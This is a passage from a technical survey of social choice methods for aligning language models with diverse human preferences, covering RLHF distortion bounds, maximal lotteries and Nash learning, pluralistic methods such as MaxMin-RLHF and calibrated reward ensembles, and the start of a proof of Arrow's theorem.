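More consistent annotators make the guarantee worse, because their choices show less about how much they care. With perfectly consistent choices, a rule that always gives one answer has no guarantee. B is almost worthless compared with A if the five who prefer A value it at 1 and nobody cares much about anything else, and the reverse is true if only the four who prefer B care and they value it at 1. Flipping a coin between A and B always gives an expected total of at least half the best one, which is a first reason to consider random answers.

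The result also applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. In the worst case, another model on the list could be about η times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked one.

### When the comparison pool differs from the starting model

The penalty for drifting from the starting model can increase the loss. In a version of Gölz and colleagues' example with η = 5, 97% of people value answer X at 1, Y at 0.2 and Z at 0. The other 3% value Z at 1 and both X and Y at 0. Y's average utility is 0.19 and Z's is 0.03.

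Suppose X makes up 99% of the comparison pool. Y and Z are then compared almost entirely with X, and both usually lose. Z wins 3.6% of its comparisons because it has a few devoted supporters, while Y wins 3.2%, so the reward model ranks Z above Y. This ranking would do no harm if the language model could learn to say X. But if the starting model almost never says X and the drift penalty keeps it that way, training moves the model from Y towards Z, which is six times worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that such losses can grow exponentially with η.

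*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the pool and the starting model. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, where developers cap the scores. If the pool matches the starting model, the distortion grows only in proportion to η, the best possible rate up to a constant factor. Otherwise, it also grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio between an answer's frequency in the pool and its frequency in the starting model. Their summary for general readers concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users disagree. The practical lesson is to be careful about reusing comparisons of another model's answers.

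### Questions that reveal more

With only one comparison per person, a developer cannot tell whether a population is indifferent between two answers or split between strong opposite preferences, because the choices divide evenly in both cases. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but a Nash or egalitarian welfare function favours the first answer, so a developer who wants to apply either function needs to know which kind of population made the choices.

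A second comparison from the same person can distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one. Suppose annotators choose between a frank and a gentle answer, and then between another such pair. In the indifferent population, the first choice doesn't help predict the second. In the divided one, most people who chose the frank answer the first time do so again. Halpern and colleagues report two proofs, one by Chidambaram and colleagues and one by Ge and colleagues, that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole mix of opinions in a population, which is enough to optimize any welfare function. Both proofs assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, along with some further conditions on the population. Chidambaram and colleagues also assume Bradley–Terry choices, while Ge and colleagues assume perfectly consistent ones. Developers would also have to record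 which comparisons came from the same person.

A rule benefits from these links between choices only if it uses them. Gölz and colleagues show that the η/2 limit still holds, even with many comparisons per person, for every rule that treats a Condorcet loser (an answer that loses every two-way contest) no better than a random guess would. Their example is the earlier population, changed slightly so that answer a narrowly loses to every rival. To beat the limit, a rule must sometimes choose an answer that a majority rejects in every comparison, because a few people care about it far more than the majority does. Many developers would hesitate to do that based on an estimated utility.

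Asking annotators to pick the best of three answers also helps, because the shares from pairwise comparisons don't show how many people rank each answer first. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these three-way choices identify the distribution of utilities almost completely, again under conditions on the distribution's structure. Halpern and colleagues also review this proof.

The time an annotator takes to choose is a third source of information about preference strength, and developers can record it without asking extra questions. A quick choice suggests a strong preference. But to convert response times into utilities, developers need a model of how response time depends on preference strength, and people also take longer when the answers are long or when they are tired.

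### A lottery for circular majorities

Comparisons can also conflict in a way that no single answer resolves. Suppose three people rank a-b-c, five rank b-c-a and four rank c-a-b. Then a beats b by 7 votes to 5, b beats c by 8 to 4, and c beats a by 9 to 3. The Borda totals are 10 for a and 13 each for b and c. A reward model therefore ties b and c for first, although majorities prefer a to b and b to c.

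A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. Here the margins are 2 votes for a over b, 4 for b over c and 6 for c over a. Let the lottery give the three answers with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. Its expected margin against a rival that always gives the same answer is

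- 6p_c − 2p_b against a,
- 2p_a − 4p_c against b,
- 4p_b − 6p_a against c.

None of the three can be negative, because the corresponding rival would then beat the lottery. But four times the first, plus six times the second, plus twice the third always equals zero, so all three must be zero. Therefore p_b = 3p_c and p_a = 2p_c, and since the probabilities add to 1, the lottery is (1/3, 1/2, 1/6).

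Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the *other* two. This is why c, which has the biggest victory, comes up least often. If the lottery gave c more often, a rival could gain an advantage by always answering b. Only the ratios between the margins matter, so the lottery would be the same if all three were half as large.

A maximal lottery is also the solution of a game in which two players each choose an answer and a randomly drawn person picks the one they prefer. If both players draw their answers from a maximal lottery, they are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives that answer every time.

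### Why the lottery achieves the best guarantee

Gölz and colleagues prove that the maximal lottery's distortion is no higher than the limit that binds every rule. The argument is short. Let U(y) be the average utility of answer y, and let ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η. This is the average steepness of the choice curve between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1, while ¼ is its steepness at 0, where it is greatest. For any two answers, the share of people who prefer y to z satisfies

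$$P(y\succ z)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\eta\left(\tfrac14\,U(y)-\ell\,U(z)\right).$$

People who prefer y can raise the share no faster than the curve's maximum slope, while people who prefer z lower it at least as fast as the curve's average slope.

Now let y be a random draw from the lottery and z the answer with the highest average utility. The lottery wins at least half its contests against z, so the left side is at least zero on average. Therefore ¼U(lottery) is at least ℓU(z), so U(z)/U(lottery) is at most 1/(4ℓ), the limit in the formula above.

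The proof uses only the fact that the lottery does not lose to the best answer. The Borda rule guarantees something weaker, a good average result against the pool, so its proof must apply the inequality twice, which gives the square.

### From a reward model to a preference model

Training a language model towards such a lottery requires a different kind of learned judge. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

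$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the solution for a single prompt is the maximal lottery. This holds even if some people are indifferent between two answers, as long as they then choose at random.

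A preference model can represent a cycle, which a single score per response cannot. It also depends much less on the comparison pool than a reward model does, because it receives both responses as input and only has to predict the outcome of that one comparison.

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three groups of people whose preferences form a cycle. If the first group makes up 32.3% of the population and the others 33.8% each, RLHF trains the model to always give the first of three answers. If the first group grows to 34.3%, RLHF trains it to always give the second. The lottery gives each answer a probability close to a third in both cases, and no probability changes by more than two percentage points.

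### Training by self-play

Developers can't list every possible answer and solve for the lottery, so they approximate it through self-play, in which the model's own answers are compared with one another during training. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use Self-Play Preference Optimization, which repeats three steps.

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The preference model compares each response with the others, and the response's reward is its average predicted share of wins.
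3. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

The reward in step 2 is a Borda score, but the rival answers come from the model's current output instead of a fixed pool, so the scores change as the model does. Among the twelve people, when the model mostly answers b, a earns the highest reward, so training shifts the model towards a. Then c does best, and after that b does again. The model can cycle indefinitely, but the average of all its past versions approaches the lottery.

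Storing every past version of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues offer two ways to avoid this. In Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. They prove that in a simplified setting the latest version converges by itself. In Nash-EMA, the opponent is a model whose parameters are a running average of past parameters.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, analyse a related algorithm that learns directly from one comparison per person. If annotators judge random pairs, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of possible pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 answers. If one answer in each pair comes from the current policy, it grows with the number of answers minus one, which is 99 here.

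### The penalty for drifting

As in RLHF, developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each player in the game now pays τ times its own KL divergence from that model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution of this penalized game as its quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always. Unlike the original game, which can have several solutions when answers tie, the penalized game has exactly one. The probability of each answer at that point satisfies

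$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\tau}.$$

This is the formula for the RLHF optimum, with the fixed reward replaced by the answer's win rate against the trained model's own answers.

The size of the penalty can decide which answer comes first. For the nine people, if the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium is as follows.

| Penalty τ | A | B | C |
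|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A strong penalty keeps some probability on C, and because B beats C unanimously, B, the Borda winner, gets the most probability. As the penalty falls, C drops out and A's one-vote advantage over B decides the outcome. A developer who adopts Nash learning to respect majorities may not get the majority's choice with the penalty at its usual strength.

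The distortion guarantee still holds with the penalty, but against a narrower benchmark. Gölz and colleagues prove that the trained model's average utility is within the same factor of the best achievable by any model that is no further from the starting model. They assume nothing about how the pool relates to the starting model.

### Experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on a simple task, in which they asked Gemma 2, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, for its favourite colour. They trained one copy with RLHF and another with self-play, both on 2,048 artificial comparisons and without a drift penalty.

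| Population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three prefer blue to red, two prefer red to blue | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same, with green last for the three and between red and blue for the two | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three people whose preferences form a cycle | Green, always | About 33% each |

Adding green changes RLHF's answer because red's Borda total rises to 7 against blue's 6. The choice of green in the last row is arbitrary, because all three colours have the same Borda score there and green won only through small random differences in the fitted rewards.

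The experiment confirms that the two methods implement different voting rules in a real language model. It gives little evidence about quality on ordinary prompts, because there were only three possible answers, the self-play reward came straight from the counts in the data instead of a learned preference model, and the researchers made a tenth of each training batch an even sample of the three colours to keep the model exploring.

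Brodkey and colleagues used real opinions but no language model. In a public tasting, 3,369 people had rated the same four coffees. The researchers simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, computed a maximal lottery that had to stay within a limited distance of equal probabilities, and measured its welfare on people whose ratings they had held back. They did this for six overlapping groups, including the whole population, and compared the result for each group with that of the group's best fixed lottery.

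The maximal lottery's distortion was 1.28 for the group that fared worst. Serving the four coffees at random, with no training, gave a lower distortion, 1.12. The trained lottery raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several subgroups. A policy that could treat groups differently reached 1.08.

Random choice did much worse in a second test. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were factually wrong. Random choice had a worst-group distortion of 1.74, compared with 1.36 for the maximal lottery and 1.07 for the group-based policy.

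These losses are modest, given that the simulated choices were perfectly consistent, a case in which the theory offers no guarantee. But neither test included reward-model training, so the tests do not show whether the lottery would have beaten it.

### How often majorities are circular

The case for using a lottery instead of picking a single winner depends partly on how common cycles are. If all rankings were equally likely and many people voted, three answers would form a cycle about 9% of the time, and ten answers would have no Condorcet winner about 49% of the time. Real opinions are more alike than random rankings, so these figures probably overstate the problem for a small set of answers.

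Nasipuri and colleagues' test on the Habermas Machine data allows a rough estimate of how often majority judgments form cycles in practice. Each of the 500 elections had four statements, which gives six pairwise majority verdicts. If those verdicts contain a cycle, any scoring of the statements must reverse at least one of them. The most accurate scores in the test reversed 1.4% of the 3,000 verdicts, or about 42, so at most about 42 elections (roughly 8%) contained a cycle, and the true number may be much lower. This rate may not hold for open requests, which have countless possible answers, because these were small groups judging a few drafts on one question.

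Ordinary training data cannot show whether people's preferences form a cycle, because a response often appears in only one comparison, and finding a cycle takes several people's judgments on at least three connected pairs. A preference model predicts the missing judgments, and its errors can create cycles that do not exist in any group's preferences. A lottery would then spread its probability over several answers because of the model's mistake.

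With so many possible answers, it is also unlikely that one beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues respond by pointing to the Smith set, the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. For a request to summarize the French Revolution, this set might contain many good summaries. A maximal lottery chooses only from the Smith set, so cycles among the best summaries may matter little to users even if they are common.

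### Random answers, near-copies and narrow majorities

Under a lottery, two people who ask the same question may get different answers, and so may one person who asks twice. Language models already vary their wording from one response to the next, and for a poem or a summary the variety can be welcome. It is harder to defend when the answers conflict on a substantive question, such as whether a patient should tell their family about a diagnosis. Nine of the twelve people prefer c to a, yet the lottery gives a twice as often as c. Any single answer would also lose to some rival, but giving it to everyone would at least treat them equally. A developer who values equal treatment could draw once from the lottery and give every user the result.

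Exact copies are harmless to a maximal lottery because they only divide their original's probability. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery however close they are to the original. Suppose x and y tie exactly, and the lottery gives each of them half the time. If we add a rewording of x that a tiny majority prefers to both, it becomes the Condorcet winner, and the lottery gives it every time. Favoring the better wording is reasonable, but a change that almost nobody notices has removed y completely. The drift penalty softens this jump because a small difference in win shares causes only a small difference in probability.

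The most serious objection concerns cases where majorities are not circular. Five of the nine people rank A first and four rank it last, and the lottery gives A every time. (A random dictatorship, which follows the first choice of a randomly drawn person, would give B four times in nine.) If one of the five joined the four, the lottery would give B every time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard following the majority as a strength, and in their colour experiment they count RLHF's compromise as an error. Among the nine people the compromise is B, which has a higher total utility than A in Case 1 of the utility table (7 against 5) and a lower one in Case 2 (4.5 against 8.2).

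The η/2 guarantee is of limited help here. It holds because people with weak preferences often choose inconsistently, which reduces their side's share of the votes. At η = 5, the five in the first case would pick A so unreliably that B would narrowly win. If their choices were perfectly consistent, A would win no matter how little they cared. The guarantee also covers only the average across the population, so a minority with firm and consistent preferences can lose on every prompt while the average stays high. Mixtures of several reward models are one attempt to prevent that.

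## Protecting minorities and groups when a model is trained

Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer a blunt answer and the other 30 prefer a gentle one. A developer may have good reason to follow the 70 on a single prompt, but following the majority is harder to justify if the same 30 people lose on a thousand prompts in a row. Pooled data don't show whether this is happening, because the records would look the same if a different 30 people lost each time and everyone got their preferred answer about 70% of the time. Several methods therefore keep groups' preferences separate until an explicit rule combines them.

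### How pooled training overrules a minority

Strong training on a single reward model amplifies this majority, as it did for the nine people. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the blunt answer 70% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% at β = 10.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured the effect on reward models. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, and varied the groups' relative sizes.

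| Larger group : smaller group | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At two to one, the reward model already predicted the smaller group's choices slightly less well than a coin flip would.

The paper also proves a lower bound on how much worse the pooled model is for a group than the model that would suit it best, with both scored by the group's own reward minus the drift penalty. The gap is at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the annotators and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so if they make up 70% and 30% of the annotators, the bound is 7/3 times as high for the smaller group.

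Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse preferences with a single reward function. Using more reward functions doesn't remove the conflict, because no single model can be ideal for two groups that want different things. But separate reward functions let a developer see who loses and choose a compromise deliberately.

### One reward function per party

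*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every comparison is labelled with a party, a person or stakeholder group whose preferences persist across prompts. In its example, half the population values three answers at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pair of answers ties in the pooled data, so the reward model may favour an answer that is worth nothing to half the people. With one reward function per party, the Nash and egalitarian rules both choose the second answer, worth ½ to everyone.

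Their method has three steps.

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry reward function for each party. Each is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the method assumes that all the parties' weights combine a few shared directions, so that every party's data helps to find those directions.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of reward functions that the data still leave plausible.
3. Score every candidate policy by its welfare under the least favourable plausible rewards, and choose the policy with the highest score.

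The third step makes the method cautious by subtracting the uncertainty from each estimate. If one policy is worth 5 to each party, give or take 0.5, and another is worth 6, give or take 2, their scores are 4.5 and 4, so the method chooses the first. Without this step, training would tend to favor responses whose rewards look high only because annotators rarely compared them.

Zhong and colleagues prove that the welfare lost shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per party, times a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy's responses. The shared directions make the estimates more accurate. The squared error grows with the number of features, d, when a party is estimated on its own, and with r² + dr²/M when M parties share r directions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 features, 5 directions and 500 parties give 75 instead of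 1,000. However, the proof requires each party to supply many more comparisons than there are features, which in practice rules out treating individual annotators as parties.

The result also depends on two choices that the data do not determine. The first is to give every party equal weight, so a party of 30 people counts as much as one of 70. The second is the fixed constant that Zhong and colleagues add to keep all the rewards positive, since comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. This constant can change which policy wins. If one policy gives two parties rewards of 6 and 1 and another gives them 3 and 3, the second has the higher Nash product, 9 against 6. If we add 10 to every reward, the first has the higher product, 176 against 169.

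### MaxMin-RLHF

Party labels are often missing. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues published in February 2024, only needs a record of which comparisons came from the same annotator. The developer chooses a number of groups and starts with that many reward models. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives their recorded choices the highest probability, refits each model on its own annotators' comparisons, and repeats until the assignments settle. The language model then trains on an egalitarian objective over the groups u:

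$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_u(x,y)\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\right).$$

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and trains the model one step towards that group's preferences.

The first test used GPT-2 and film reviews. Four fifths of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and one fifth wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This was an easy case because the two preferences were compatible.

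The second test used Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and 60 training annotators simulated by GPT-4. The clustering sorted every annotator correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model beat the original Tulu 2 by each group's standards. The win rates, averaged over three pairs of groups, were as follows.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
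| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The clustering used evenly split groups, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison, and the advantage there is small. Each test had only 50 prompts, so the standard error of a single win rate is about seven percentage points.

Later work has looked for more efficient methods. *MPO* (2025) points to practical limitations of MaxMin-RLHF and instead combines models already trained for different preferences. According to Zhong and colleagues, Xiong and Singh (2025) developed a more efficient way to optimize non-linear welfare functions over several groups.

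### Ensembles that reproduce the split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a small ensemble of weighted reward models without using annotator identities. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the 70/30 case, a model that scores blunt answers higher would have a weight of 0.7 and one that scores gentle answers higher would have a weight of 0.3. The calibration error is the squared difference between the total weight and the annotator share, averaged over pairs.

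The paper proves that an error of ε takes a number of reward models proportional to 1/ε, however large the population is. As in an opinion poll, if we draw k people at random and give their reward functions equal weight, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share. This error is at most 1/(4k). At least one possible draw does as well as the average, so 25 reward models can achieve an error of 0.01, a typical miss of about ten percentage points.

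That proof shows that a good ensemble exists but not how to find it. Finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. In practice, the researchers train the reward models one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and readjust the weights after adding each model.

They tested this on four datasets that averaged 3.5 to 10 judgments per comparison, using reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The benchmark was the best possible single model that must pick a side on every pair, which has a squared error of at least 0.3² = 0.09 on a pair where judgments split 70/30. Ensembles of two to four models beat this benchmark on new prompts in all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

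A single Bradley–Terry model could also predict a 70% share, by scoring the blunt answer 0.85 points higher. The advantage of the ensemble is that a developer can then train a separate language model on each reward function, so strong training on the majority's reward doesn't erase the minority's. The system can pick one of these language models at random in proportion to its weight, or let the user choose.

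Pairwise shares do not show people's first choices, so even a perfectly calibrated ensemble may not match the real groups. Suppose there is also a mixed answer, partly blunt and partly gentle, and consider two populations of 100 people.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt, then mixed, then gentle | 70 | 40 |
| Gentle, then mixed, then blunt | 30 | 0 |
| Mixed, then blunt, then gentle | 0 | 30 |
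| Gentle, then blunt, then mixed | 0 | 30 |

In both populations, people split 70/30 on every pair of answers. An ensemble that copies either population is therefore perfectly calibrated to both, even though only the second includes people who rank the mixed answer first.

### Influence in proportion to size

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works out how much proportionality pairwise data can support despite this ambiguity. It groups people by first choice and requires the model to give each answer with probability at least α times the share of people who rank it first. Its rule finds u(y), answer y's smallest vote share against any rival, and gives each answer a probability proportional to its u. People who rank y first prefer it to every rival, so their share is at most u(y).

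With only the blunt and gentle answers, the probabilities are exactly 70% for blunt and 30% for gentle. Adding the mixed answer makes u 0.7 for blunt and 0.3 for each of the other two, so the probabilities become 54% for blunt and 23% each for gentle and mixed. Whichever of the two populations is real, the probability of each group's favourite answer is at least 77% of that group's share.

A proportional rule cannot also guarantee the Condorcet winner, which here would mean giving the blunt answer every time. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards the answers with the highest u. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the most proportional setting, the chosen film beat a random one 60% of the time, and the worst-served group's favourite was chosen 49% as often as the group's share required. At the opposite extreme, these figures were 78%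 and zero. The second figure was also zero for RLHF and Nash learning, which had win rates of about 78% and 77%.

The differences were smaller when the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on preferences from GPT-4.1. On questions of style, the proportional version gave the worst-served group 50% of its required share, compared with 38% for direct preference optimization, and its win rate was less than one point lower.

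In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) seek proportionality from a rule that always ranks the same responses in the same way. They work in linear social choice and assume that each group's feature weights are known. The usual method is to average the weights. If a 70% majority has weights θ and a 30% minority has weights −θ, the average is 0.4θ, which ranks everything as the majority does. The minority then disagrees with the ranking of every pair.

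Their alternative, the angular mean, is the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to the groups' weights, with each group counted in proportion to its size. Here it is 54° from the majority's weights and 126° from the minority's. If the differences between responses point in all directions equally often, two sets of weights agree on a fraction 1 − angle/180° of pairs, so the ranking agrees with the majority on 70% of pairs and with the minority on 30%. Baharav and colleagues prove that, under this symmetry condition, every group gets at least its proportional share of agreement on average over many rankings.

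In this example, though, the extra agreement comes from putting weight on some feature that neither group cares about, not from weighing the minority's reasons. A direction 54° from the majority's has a weight of 0.59 on the disputed feature and 0.81 on the irrelevant one. Random rankings would agree with everyone on half the pairs, which is more than the guaranteed level for any group smaller than half. The angular mean prevents a ranking from reversing a minority's views on every pair, but it does not ensure that the minority wins where it cares most.

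The researchers compared the rules on feature weights estimated for people who had judged kidney allocation, food donation and self-driving car dilemmas. On the original data, people were similar enough that all the rules performed almost equally well. Proportionality for individuals is also an easy test to pass. Among 404 people in the kidney data, the worst-served person agreed with the ranking over 130 times as often as required, but still on only a third of pairs. When the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most, the worst-served person in the kidney data got 0.3 times the required agreement under the ordinary average and 3.3 times under the angular mean.

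### Voting when the model answers

Groups' preferences can also be kept separate until a user asks a question. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a jury of personal reward models. Each juror's reward function is a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions, so adding a person only requires estimating their weights. The language model writes several candidate answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. As values change, developers can recruit new jurors without retraining the language model.

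Freedman tested the idea on invented jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with weights on six moral values such as care, equality and respect for authority. Reward functions estimated from 20 comparisons per juror ranked between 86% and 91% of answer pairs in the same order as the true ones. When all 30 jurors came from one century, four voting rules usually chose the same answer. When the jury mixed centuries, the rules agreed on one question in three. On gender equality, plurality and instant-runoff voting most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule most often chose the 20th-century jury's. Freedman set the weights by hand, so the experiment shows how the procedure works but not how real people would vote.

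An explicit vote makes it easier to check who outvoted whom, but it doesn't protect the minority. If developers draw 30 jurors at random from the 70/30 population, the blunt answer wins about 99% of the time under any of the four rules. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids a single winner. The method consults a few simulated people who represent the population on the question at hand, and the language model combines their views.

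### Personal models

If each user already has their own reward function, developers could skip the vote and train or steer a model for each user. The 70 would get blunt answers and the 30 gentle ones. Like letting users set the weights on objectives, this works well for tone, length or level of detail but less well for answers that affect other people.

Some decisions also have a single outcome for everyone, such as whether an online community removes a post. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* cites the risk of echo chambers, in which a model reinforces each user's existing biases, as one reason for keeping the ensemble small.

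Personal models also need data from each person. Freedman cites a 2025 result by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons are enough to estimate the weights one person gives to a set of shared reward functions. This assumes that developers have already learned those functions from a much larger dataset. If none of the functions reflects something a minority cares about, no set of weights can represent that concern.

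### The 70/30 case under each method

In the table below, each person values their favourite answer at 1, their least favourite at 0 and the mixed answer at 0.6. The rules may choose at random, and the reward models capture the two groups correctly.

| Method | Blunt and gentle only | Mixed answer added | Average value to the 70 and to the 30, with the mixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model, no drift penalty | Blunt | Blunt | 1 and 0 |
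| MaxMin-RLHF | Half blunt, half gentle | Mixed | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Nash welfare, groups weighted by size | 70% blunt, 30% gentle | 25% blunt, 75% mixed | 0.70 and 0.45 |
| Sampling from a calibrated ensemble | 70% blunt, 30% gentle | 70% blunt, 30% gentle | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | 70% blunt, 30% gentle | 54% blunt, 23% mixed, 23% gentle | 0.68 and 0.37 |
| Freedman's jury | Blunt, in 99% of juries | Blunt, in 99% of juries | 0.99 and 0.01 |
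| Personal models | Each person's favourite | Each person's favourite | 1 and 1 |

The angular mean has no row because it is proportional only across many comparisons. On this one it would always give the same answer.

Sampling from the ensemble gives the 70 the same average value as size-weighted Nash welfare but gives the 30 a third less. The 30 lose out because sampling ignores second choices, and both groups prefer the mixed answer to an even chance of the other two. Nash welfare can take this preference into account because it uses how much people value each answer, which is the information that comparisons reveal least reliably. The result for MaxMin-RLHF also depends on these values. If the mixed answer were worth 0.4 to everyone instead of 0.6, MaxMin-RLHF would go back to giving blunt and gentle answers equally often, which would give the 30 as much influence as the 70.

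### Who defines the groups

Some of these results depend on how the groups are drawn. Suppose a developer splits the 70 by age into two parties of 35 with identical preferences. Nash welfare with equal weight for each party, as in Zhong and colleagues' method, then gives blunt answers two thirds of the time instead of half. The split does not change the results of MaxMin-RLHF or of Nash welfare that weights each person equally.

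If there are too few groups, pooling preferences within each group can overrule a minority, just as pooling the whole population does. Defining groups by demographic categories only partly solves this. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, demographic attributes explain only part of the variation in preferences, and annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

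Learning the groups from the data requires enough comparisons per person. If two groups have opposite preferences and each member follows their own group's preference 70% of the time, sorting annotators by the majority of their choices puts 78% of them in the right group after three comparisons each and 92% after eleven. Calibrated ensembles avoid this problem but need several people to judge the same pair.

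### When the worst-off group takes control

Because the egalitarian rule ignores group size, it can give a tiny group control. Suppose 97 people value one answer at 10 and another at 5, while three people value them at 0 and 1. The rule chooses the second answer, which is 5 points worse for each of the 97 people and 1 point better for each of the other three. A group that rates nearly every answer badly has even more influence. If such a group approves only of answers that call vaccines a hoax, its expected reward will stay the lowest, and MaxMin-RLHF will keep training towards its preferences.

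Comparisons also don't show whether one group is worse off than another. Subtracting 10 from all of one group's rewards could make it the worst-off group, even though its members' preferences stay the same.

Developers could instead cap the harm to each group. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that protecting the worst-off is a special case of this approach. Developers could also remove extreme reward models from an ensemble, meaning those that disagree with the population far more often than the best one does. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that an ensemble can drop these models with a limited loss of calibration.

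But that test can't distinguish an extreme view from one that is merely outnumbered. If 10% of people disagree with the other 90% on every pair, the minority's reward model disagrees with a random annotator 90% of the time, and the majority's 10% of the time. If the outlier threshold is eight times the lowest rate, the minority's model is an outlier, and removing it leaves a calibration error of only 0.01. Zhong and colleagues leave people to make that distinction before training, and take as given both the list of parties and which of their preferences are admissible.

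## Impossibility theorems and strategic feedback

Every rule in the preceding sections lacks some desirable property. Under the Borda count, a third answer can reverse the order of two others, and proportional rules can't guarantee that the Condorcet winner is chosen. Arrow's theorem proves that any rule for combining rankings of three or more options must lack at least one such property. The related Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns whether people have reason to report their preferences honestly, which matters once annotators understand how their answers shape a model.

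### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of a finite group of people into one group ranking of three or more alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four conditions on such rules: unanimity (which it calls weak Pareto), independence of irrelevant alternatives, unrestricted domain and non-dictatorship. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the group's order of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two. Unrestricted domain means that the rule must handle any combination of individual rankings. Non-dictatorship means that there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

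No rule meets all four conditions. The proof uses decisive sets, which are groups of people who get their way on every pair of alternatives whenever they agree. The unanimity condition makes the whole population decisive, and the proof then shrinks this set to one person in two steps.

1. Suppose a set G gets its way on a against b when everyone else disagrees. Let the members of G rank a-b-c, and let everyone else prefer b to both a and c. Then a finishes above b because G gets its way, and b finishes above c by unanimity, so a finishes above c. Nobody outside G had to take a side on a against c, so by independence G gets its way on that pair whatever the others think. Repeating the argument covers every pair.
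2. Split a decisive set into X and Y, and call everyone else Z. Let X rank a-b-c, Y rank b-c-a and Z rank c-a-b, which is a Condorcet cycle. X and Y agree on b over c, so b finishes above c. If a also finishes above c, X has won that pair against everyone else, and by step 1 X is decisive. Otherwise b finishes above a, which only Y wanted, so Y is decisive.

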